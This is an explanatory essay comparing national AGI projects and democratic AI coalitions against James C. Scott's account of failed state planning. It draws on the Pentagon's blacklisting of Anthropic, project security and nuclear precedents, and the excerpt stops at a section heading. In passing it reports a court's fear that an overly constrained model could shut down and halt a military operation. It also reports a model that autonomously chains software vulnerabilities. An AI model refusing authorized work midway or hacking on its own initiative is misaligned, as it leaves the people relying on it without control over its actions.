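# National AGI projects and democratic AI coalitions as plans for controlling superintelligence

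## The two plans and Scott's account of failed state schemes

National AGI projects and democratic AI coalitions are two kinds of plan for settling who controls the most powerful AI before anyone has built it. In a national project, a government directs the work, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. In a democratic coalition, a group of democracies gains a large lead in AI over its rivals and then offers a share of the benefits to countries that accept its conditions. The best-known versions of these plans come from people who work or have worked at American AI companies. They have appeared since 2024, mostly as arguments about national security and competition with China.

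The political scientist James C. Scott asked in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) why so many well-meant state schemes to improve society ended in disaster. His answer gives a set of conditions that readers can check a new plan against.

### Terms

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers on these plans do not always distinguish the two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and pictures it as a country of geniuses in a data centre, which is well past the threshold for AGI.

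A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents. A country could have the best AI in the world for years without having one, because it might still be unable to stop a rival's submarines from firing back.

### The two plans

A national project is a government-directed effort to build AGI or superintelligence, whether or not the state owns the companies that do the work. The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading American labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government and the large cloud-computing firms. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would control what they built. He argues that startups cannot keep out Chinese spies,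 that no chief executive should hold the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal, and that hard safety decisions under pressure need a serious chain of command. He presents the project mainly as a forecast. He thinks Washington will step in whether anyone likes it or not, and that the open questions are when it will do so and how competently.

A democratic coalition is an alliance of democracies that pools AI resources, denies them to adversaries and admits others on conditions. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called this an "entente strategy". The members would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use the resulting lead to build military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries in return for support. This would isolate the worst adversaries and leave them better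 off giving up the contest than continuing it. He described the strategy as his current guess at the best way to let democracies set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

The two kinds of plan overlap. Aschenbrenner's national project comes with an inner alliance of democracies and an offer to states outside it. Amodei thinks the coalition would need close cooperation between governments and private AI companies, though he does not ask the state to absorb the companies.

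Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later study of how to set up and secure a national superintelligence project, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before his essay took the idea into the mainstream. Amodei's essay followed in October. On 19 November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. MeriTalk reported that the top recommendation of 32 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or beats humans in every cognitive domain and outdoes the sharpest minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

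Anthropic and Amodei returned to the idea of the coalition more urgently in 2026. Both cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to selected partners that April, which could find and chain together software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, described one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and another in which the two countries are about even. The company argued that the outcome depended largely on export controls, the legal limits on supplying chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models to foreign states or persons. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition again and added conditions of membership, including the rejection of AI-powered repression.

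Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic consider leads of different lengths. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic calls a lead of one to two years enormously advantageous but does not claim it would defeat a nuclear deterrent.

### Designed endgames and step-by-step adjustment

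A designed endgame is a plan in which planners choose a final arrangement for advanced AI in advance and judge each measure by whether it brings that arrangement closer. The alternative is to adjust step by step. Planners deal with the current danger, check whether the measure fixed it, and use the result to choose the next one. This approach may lead to an arrangement nobody intended.

Aschenbrenner titles his closing pages "The endgame" and hopes to bring a broad group of countries under an American-led umbrella for the world after superintelligence. Amodei wrote in 2024 of a possible "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

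Amodei's 2026 essay also argues for adjusting regulation step by step. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody could tell what form the serious risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed them. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. He now considers the risks clear and wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft. He thinks harsher measures may be needed, perhaps soon, but does not want to impose them yet. He bases his case partly on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules. When a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, he says, items that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

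One essay contains both approaches, and the line between them is not always sharp. The coalition of 2026 would grow "iteratively", starting with like-minded democracies and adding other countries as they came to meet its standards. The goal is fixed, however. Democracies lead, and ideally the whole world joins. Anthropic even objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Aschenbrenner defers most of the institutional detail of his project. These plans can be called designed endgames because each has a chosen outcome, though none is a full blueprint.

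### Scott's four conditions for disaster

Scott, who taught at Yale and died in 2024, came to the subject of planning by asking why states had always seemed to be the enemy of people who move around, such as nomads, hill farmers and runaway slaves. He came to see attempts to settle them as part of a larger effort to make society "legible", that is, to arrange it so that officials could more easily tax it, conscript from it and prevent rebellion. That led him to the great failures of the twentieth century: collectivization in Russia, the Great Leap Forward in China, and forced villagization in Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia. He argued that the worst of these needed four conditions at once.

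One is the administrative ordering of nature and society. Officials replace varied local practices with a scheme they can read from the centre, such as permanent surnames, standard weights or a land register. Scott's model case is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Its practitioners measured a forest by its yearly yield of saleable timber and left out fodder, thatch, medicinal bark and the villagers' grazing and gathering. He compared such simplifications to abridged maps that a state can force the ground to match. For example, a register of taxable landholders that has the force of law creates a system of ownership as well as describing one. He did not think this sinister in itself, since modern welfare and citizenship depend on the same tools.

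The second condition is high modernism: strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above by scientific plan. Scott called it a faith that borrowed the legitimacy of science, and he thought its believers were unscientifically optimistic about what a plan could achieve. They treated inherited customs as worthless until science had justified them. They saw political disagreement as an obstacle to solutions that specialists already had, and they believed that only people with the right knowledge were fit to rule. They were also sure enough of a better future to demand heavy sacrifices for it. High modernism had followers on the left and the right, and Scott's list of its leading figures includes Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara and the Shah of Iran. It also served engineers and officials, who stood to gain status and power from a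 world that ran on plans.

Neither an ordering bureaucracy nor a high-modernist creed is enough to ruin a country. For that, Scott argued, there must also be an authoritarian state, willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design, and a civil society too weak to resist. Civil society here means the associations, press, unions, universities, companies and citizens able to act and object independently of the state. Where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens, he thought, high-modernist ideas could spur useful reform, and he reminded his readers that they all benefit from some of the results. (In a later chapter he merges the first two conditions and counts three, which does not alter the argument.)

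The four conditions explain how a state can force a scheme through, but Scott gave a separate reason for why the scheme then fails. Any working factory, farm or city depends on habits and improvisations that no plan records. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers follow the official rules to the letter, and production nearly stops. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for knowledge that comes only from practical experience, and he thought planners destroyed it without noticing that their own schemes relied on it.

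Scott applied the same criticism to large-scale capitalism, which also simplifies and standardizes, though its simplification has to be profitable. He was not arguing against planning as such, or against the state. The political scientist Henry Farrell, an admirer, argues in *High Modernism made our world* that Scott was far stronger on what goes wrong than on what to do instead, and that hardly anyone, peasants included, wants to go back to a society built on peasant knowledge.

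### Villagization in Tanzania

Tanzania is one of the milder cases in Scott's book, and the conditions are easier to tell apart there than in the Soviet Union under Stalin. Between 1973 and 1976, the government of Julius Nyerere moved at least 5 million people into planned villages. His aims were humane. Most rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads, and he wanted to bring them schools, clinics, clean water and better farming.

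Officials found it hard to reach, count or advise the people in those homesteads, with their shifting plots and grazing routes. The administrative ordering was the planned village, which solved this problem by putting houses in rows, often beside a road, with fields that an agricultural officer could inspect. The high modernism was the assumption that this layout was also more productive, and that farmers who worked differently did so because they were backward. Few officials asked what advantages the old settlement pattern had.

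Nyerere had insisted for years that people should join the villages by choice. Too few did, and in late 1973 he announced that living in villages was now compulsory. Officials and militia moved families, and in some places they destroyed the old houses so that nobody could return. Tanzania was a one-party state, which left little room for organized opposition. The ruling party had already shut down the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of villages that had taken up communal farming on its own terms.

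The planners put many villages on land that could not support permanent cultivation, or a long walk from usable fields. Farmers could no longer use their detailed knowledge of the soil and rainfall on their old plots. Food production suffered, and the country had to import large amounts of grain. The disaster was still much less severe than the Soviet one. People slipped away, smuggled, traded unofficially and delayed complying, and a weak state could not stop them. Scott thought this resistance had made villagization far less destructive in practice than in theory, which fits his claim that the worst outcomes happen only where society cannot resist.

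### Three liberal barriers, and war

Liberal democracies have also had high modernists, but Scott found barriers that held them back. One is the popular belief in a private sphere where the state may not legitimately interfere. Planners either share this belief or fear the political backlash from ignoring it. Another is the private economy, along with the liberal doctrine that an economy is far too complex for any administration to manage in detail.

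Scott thinks the most important barrier by far is working representative institutions. He borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen's explanation of why open societies avoid famine. Rulers do not go hungry themselves, but a free press makes hunger public and voters punish officials who let it spread. In the same way, planners in a democracy have to accommodate local opinion or see voters undo their work. Scott's case for the barriers is much thinner than his case for the four conditions. He gives the barriers only a few pages, and he cut a draft study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's large regional development scheme, to shorten the book. That study would have shown high modernism at work inside a democracy.

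Scott wrote that war often radically weakens civil society and makes people readier to accept a new order, while the emergency helps rulers take emergency powers. During the mobilizations of the twentieth century, even Britain and the United States became "directly administered societies". He conceded that there may be no alternative to planning when a single goal, such as winning a war, seems to override every other. His main example bears directly on the private economy, but he did not show how war lowers each of the three barriers.

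Walther Rathenau, an engineer who headed the large German electrical firm AEG, took charge of Germany's Office of War Raw Materials in the First World War. He realized that the war effort would depend on raw materials and transport, and planned the rationing of both. Central planning gradually extended to munitions, prices, civilian rations and labour. A kind of state socialism replaced private industry, and the biggest enterprises had outgrown their nominal owners. The system worked by its own standard, because Germany kept its armies in the field long after most observers had predicted collapse.

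Scott tentatively proposed this episode as the birth of twentieth-century high modernism because of the lesson people drew from it. Rathenau saw the wartime partnership of firms, technocrats and the state as the outline of a progressive peacetime society. Engineers and planners elsewhere imagined what the same effort could do for popular welfare. Lenin regarded the German war economy as the prototype of a socialized one, and he and his advisers drew directly on Rathenau's work when they planned the Soviet economy.

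## How a government would take over frontier AI development

The German state joined forces with its largest firms after a war had begun. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to do something similar with frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, even in peacetime. In *Situational Awareness*, he bases his view of how quickly this would probably happen on the US response to Covid in spring 2020. At the end of February, hardly anyone in authority was taking the virus seriously. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

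### From the first alarm to a secure site

The sequence starts with progress that officials cannot ignore. Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner expected that by about 2025 or 2026 AI would earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. A year or two later, AI agents would be automating software engineering and other office work. During this period, the first demonstrations of AI's dangers would frighten people, perhaps when a model helped a novice make a biological weapon or broke into critical systems on its own. News that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading American labs could cause the same alarm.

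Each shock would win over more scientists, executives and officials, much as laboratory results won over physicists who had doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, when people in the Pentagon and in closed congressional briefings would start to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The labs would then "voluntarily" agree to merge, as he puts it, and he compares the merger to the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023. Congress would probably have to take part, because the chips and power would cost trillions of dollars and the executive would need a check on its power. Between late 2026 and 2028, the few hundred core researchers would move to their secure site, and work would start on a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

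He expects the government to be very late and clumsy, as it was at first with the atomic bomb. He also worries that officials might realise what is happening only when AI is already automating AI research. By then, he thinks, foreign spies would have the labs' secrets. A couple of years' warning would leave time for a crash security programme and for building a merged lab that works.

### Espionage, safety and defence

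Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of espionage alone makes a government project necessary. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies them has the model. He doubts that a private company could protect them from a state whose top intelligence priority was stealing them. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, rooms built for classified work and less freedom to leave. The data centres would also need protection against physical attack, which he thinks only a government can provide.

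The safety argument is about who should make urgent decisions. Competing labs have a commercial reason to keep going when they should stop. A country with a lead could use part of it for safety work, but only if its labs slowed down together. Aschenbrenner would accept ordinary regulation if AI were developing slowly, but he thinks it could not keep up with AI that improves itself within a year. He imagines that safety tests on the next model look ambiguous and a three-month delay would help to clarify them. Then intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it, so someone has to decide at once, on poor data. He is not confident that a government would choose well, but he thinks leaving the choice to startups is worse.

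The third reason is military. He expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so the armed forces would have to rebuild within a few years. They would first have to defend against superhuman hacking, engineered pathogens, and drone swarms able to destroy the nuclear deterrent before anyone could use it. He infers from this that an elected government should hold the chain of command.

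These reasons support different amounts of state control. Preventing espionage takes guards, vetting and help from the intelligence agencies, which a government could supply to separate companies. The safety argument supports more control, because it requires someone who can make every American lab pause. But a merged lab would still be racing China, which is the race he uses as his example.

### Electricity, jet engines and the claim of inevitability

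Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", though the same chapter contains a good deal of advocacy. He calls the project the only sane option available, says that an earlier start seems better, and asks people who study American research institutions to work out how to make it effective. If officials prepare for a project because an influential writer has told them it is coming, the forecast itself makes the project more likely.

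An obvious objection to the forecast is that many other technologies meet the conditions he lists. Electricity spread fast, gave the countries that had it a huge advantage over those that did not, and is essential to making almost every modern weapon. The same is largely true of steel, explosives, computers and jet engines. Yet the American government became a customer, often not the largest one, rather than gathering the country's electrical engineers at a secret site. It could leave most of the industry open because it only had to guard the last few steps of weapons production. A rival that understands jet engines still cannot build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the people who have built one. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees nearly the whole chain of production.

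Whether AI is more like a bomb or like electricity depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a weapon. If armed forces must add secret data, special tools and their own equipment before a model is of much use to them, they can guard those additions and buy the model as they buy electricity.

But a stolen model is much closer to a finished product than a stolen turbine is, because the thief gets the result of an enormous training run. Large clusters of advanced chips are also a bottleneck that a state can monitor, like uranium enrichment. And Claude Mythos Preview was a capable hacking tool without any secret military additions. Mythos supports both sides, however, because a private company decided to restrict it.

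The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that the state must own or merge the labs, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the state will become deeply involved, which is the one Aschenbrenner mostly defends. He allows that the project need not look like literal nationalization and that defence contracts might be enough. This makes his forecast hard to refute, since any sufficiently large set of contracts would satisfy it. Events could still contradict his more specific predictions that the labs will merge, Congress will provide trillions of dollars and the project will move to a secure site.

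### From contracts to state ownership

Strict nationalization means the state owns the AI companies. "Soft nationalization" means it controls them through contracts, orders or laws without owning them. The lightest form of government involvement is to offer labs money or infrastructure without directing their work.

Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, private companies that build its weapons. Boeing also used what it learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner, and he expects AI companies to similarly sell civilian versions of their systems once the initial danger has passed. He concedes that private companies would have an unusually large role for something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a complete one.

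The best-known official proposal also belongs at the contract end of the range, despite its name. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission first recommends that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to advance the policy "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". It should also direct the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX Rating", the government's highest defence priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before all others. The text does not mention merging labs, moving researchers or taking ownership.

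Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president that called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. By November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was leading with a different recommendation. The first entry in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

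Outright ownership would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The government would also have to compensate the owners. Some people favour public ownership to give citizens a share of the profits.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, lists six ways a government can put pressure on AI labs without owning them. It can redirect chips and electricity to the labs it prefers, or make one lab share its data, weights and methods with another. It can offer subsidies and loan guarantees with conditions attached. It can also push for its own candidates on a company's board, use visas and security clearances to steer researchers, and write regulations that burden one company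 more than others. Redirected chips, shared data and subsidies mainly strengthen the labs that cooperate. Regulation can slow a lab that resists, but it does little to improve the others.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The main existing legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize and in part compel production for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it on Anthropic. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that barred the use of Anthropic's model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February.

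Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act, which Hegseth was probably threatening to use. The first lets the government require a company to fill government orders before any others. For an AI lab, this would mean giving the government priority access to the same product other customers get. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it.

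The second power is broader and much less tested. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. It is unclear whether the power covers products that a company does not make. Some federal agencies have claimed that it does, but the act does not clearly authorize this, and a regulation lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

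That question matters because the Pentagon could have made either of two demands. It could have asked for the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The government would argue that this is the same product on new terms, and Anthropic that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the point is contested but that the sweeping language on allocation favours the government. Or the Pentagon could have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the model's own restraints. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and courts have recently been sceptical when the executive claims vast powers under ambiguous laws. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because a company's training choices may count as editorial ones.

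In a third, milder use of the act, President Biden relied on the information-gathering powers in Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. The government has since rescinded the order that required these reports.

None of these powers amounts to the takeover that Aschenbrenner describes. Priority orders could get a project chips, electricity and access to models. Rozenshtein doubts that the act could force a lab to build a new system, and he describes no power in it that would let a president merge companies or make researchers move to a desert. Still, the Pentagon did not have to win in court for its threat to work. Other leading labs had reportedly already agreed to its terms for unclassified work. Government pressure could similarly lead labs to agree to the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner forecasts.

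### The blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth then took a different measure from the one he had threatened. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned the company from the whole federal government, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

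Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling rests on a distinction between choosing another supplier because the Pentagon dislikes Anthropic's terms, which is allowed, and using other powers to punish the company for refusing and for criticizing the government in public, which is not.

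On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the judges also accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorized.

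The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

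The dispute is the best evidence so far of how Washington treats a frontier lab that refuses its demands, and that treatment is poorly suited to a national project. A project needs the leading labs to take part, but the designation drove one of them out of the Pentagon's systems. Before the designation, Rozenshtein had pointed out that the government was contradicting itself by calling Anthropic's technology so essential that it might have to compel access, and so risky that it might have to remove it. The blacklist hurt Anthropic, which told the court that it had lost billions of dollars in business, and other labs will have noticed. But the company did not give way, and one court overturned half of the case against it.

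### What it would take to secure a project

*America's Superintelligence Project* is the result of a year's research by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI into the practical side of a national project. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators, and took some of the operators on a tour of a working AI data centre.

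One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the data centre, which had cost about $2 billion. The centre's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Simple additions to the site could have blocked the cheapest versions of the attack. The supply chain was harder to fix, because moving production to the United States or its allies would take years. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, and a single Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers. These chips keep running when the server is off, and whoever controls them has a way into the server.

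Staffing is also a problem. A senior researcher at one lab told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. The Harrises argue that Beijing pressures such people through relatives in China. With strict vetting, a project would therefore lose some of its best scientists, and the surveillance that normally goes with weapons work would slow down the rest. The project would also have to guard ideas as well as weights, because a ten-minute conversation with one expert can convey an idea worth months of experiments.

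The Harrises recommend new data centres far from cities, faster and more thorough security clearances, and offensive operations against rival projects from the first day. They think the Department of Energy is the most likely owner because it has experience with supercomputers, secure facilities and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the officials and specialists they asked doubted that the government could run frontier research day to day. The state would supervise, and it would oversee and pay for security and safety, which investors will not fund. Private investors would continue to fund the research itself in return for a share of the profits.

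*America's Superintelligence Project* also exposes a weakness in Aschenbrenner's sequence of alarm, then consensus, then construction. The Harrises agree that Congress would probably pay for a project only after a demonstration as frightening as a weapon of mass destruction. But they argue that it would then be too late to build the project with reasonable security. They wanted work on a fully secure site to start within months of their April 2025 report.

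Readers cannot check much of this, because most of the sources are anonymous and the Harrises blacked out long passages, including the details of the cheap attack. The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab rests on the judgement of former officials. The dependence on foreign components is easier to verify, and it would affect both a national project and a private data centre.

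### How much computing power a project could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for the research group Epoch AI what such a project might achieve by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool private computing power and spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year in today's economy. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4%, or about $122 billion a year.

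They measured the result in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A dollar spent on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. The calculation for a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with performance per dollar rising 30% a year. The 0.4 reflects chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, and the final 2 reflects a less precise number format that doubles the speed. A second method, based on trends in Nvidia's sales, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model trained by July 2025.

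The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. Berg and Ho thought this manageable, because American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority. They were less sure about the supply of chips, which a war over Taiwan could cut off, and about the smaller experiments that very large training runs depend on, which take time regardless of funding. They did not predict that a project would happen.

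Their figures suggest that the government's money would matter less than its power to pool what companies already have. The Harrises cite a forecast that the large cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, which is more than the government would provide by spending the same share of GDP as it did on Apollo. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year, even without other help. But their calculation counts three years of spending up to 2027, so a project that began now could hit the target on time only by taking over chips that companies had already bought.

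### What a seizure could lose

A government that takes over a lab gets its chips, but the research team may become less productive or leave. In a thought experiment based on the Anthropic dispute, jhallard describes a lab that the government forces to remove a model's refusals. The lab complies but takes twice as long as usual, because people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Then three or four senior researchers resign. They are rich enough to leave and can join a competitor at once, and they take with them unwritten knowledge of which training choices work and why, which is very close to Scott's *mētis*. Investors and customers start to worry, and the government props up the company in return for board seats, but the lab it now controls is no longer at the frontier. The Harrises were more hopeful after their interviews, because many researchers see the work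 as a calling and would put up with a remote, closely watched site rather than miss it. jhallard also gives a reason to doubt the essay's conclusion. Labs are automating their research as fast as they can, and a lab that depends on 15 executives is far easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable scientists, so a government that waits might get what it wants without a fight.

### Where things stood in December 2026

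The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, borrows from the Manhattan Project more openly than any other federal programme. The order compares the mission to the wartime project in urgency and ambition and assigns it to the Department of Energy, the agency the Harrises had chosen. The mission is more modest than that comparison suggests. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, use them to train scientific models, and have AI agents test hypotheses and automate experiments. This is meant to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. AI companies take part by agreement, and the order does not merge them or take control of their models.

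Nationalization has appeared in Senate bills as an option to study. One bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. The department would also draw up possible responses, including "potential nationalization," in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

The administration has chosen a lighter arrangement based on voluntary commitments. AI companies and President Trump signed these commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anthropic had lost its appeal against the Pentagon's blacklist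 four days before the accord was signed.

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to be growing sombre by about now. Some of the early steps have happened roughly when he predicted, including the alarming demonstration, if Mythos counts as one. But the consensus he expected has not formed. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. The labs remain separate competitors, and Congress has not approved the trillions of dollars he expected. Aschenbrenner allowed until 2028 for the project to begin, so he could still be right about the date. He did not foresee that the first serious clash between Washington and a frontier lab would be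 over the terms of a contract, or that the Pentagon would respond by blacklisting the lab.

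## What the nuclear precedents show

Each part of these plans has a model in nuclear history. Aschenbrenner models his government takeover on the Manhattan Project and his alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research. He models his offer to other countries on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear aid. Amodei also compares his own offer to Atoms for Peace.

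### An industry built from nothing

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, about 80% of that was spent on the plants that made enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Only 4% went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, though people tend to associate the project with the physicists there. Wellerstein thinks Germany never came close to a bomb because it never built such an industry, which mattered much more than any gap in its physicists' understanding.

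The Manhattan Project grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to 125,310 workers in mid-1944. That figure understates how many people took part, because turnover was high. At Hanford, about a fifth of the construction workers quit or lost their jobs every month. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

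General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, had no atomic industry to take over, so he hired companies to create one. DuPont, for instance, built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. This is a better precedent for a national project that works through contracts than for one that merges existing firms. Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers at a secure site correspond to Los Alamos, which cost much less than Oak Ridge or Hanford. The counterparts of Oak Ridge and Hanford are chip factories and data centres, which private companies already run for their own customers.

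### How Congress paid for a secret

At first, officials paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In a 1945 memo, posted online by the research institute IEER (2015), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson explained that the funds came from the Army Corps of Engineers and a budget line called "Expediting Production". He had told a House subcommittee about the project in secret sessions, but only in general terms.

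By 1944 the administration feared Germany was moving faster, and it wanted money specifically for the bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and a few colleagues briefed seven or eight congressional leaders and asked them to hide the request and discourage debate. Congress then approved $800 million under the same vague heading. The reporter Catie Edmondson, whom Statecraft interviewed in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, searched the floor debate records and found no questions about the money.

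A few legislators became suspicious. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about the project, and Stimson persuaded him to trust the War Department. Truman learned what the project was building only after he became president in April 1945. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman, inspected military sites at his own expense, but the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge. He kept asking until he was allowed to visit, but by then Roosevelt had died and the plants were running.

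Most of the workers did not know what they were making. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked about the job at his interview and was told only that it was secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*.

### Going on after Germany had dropped out

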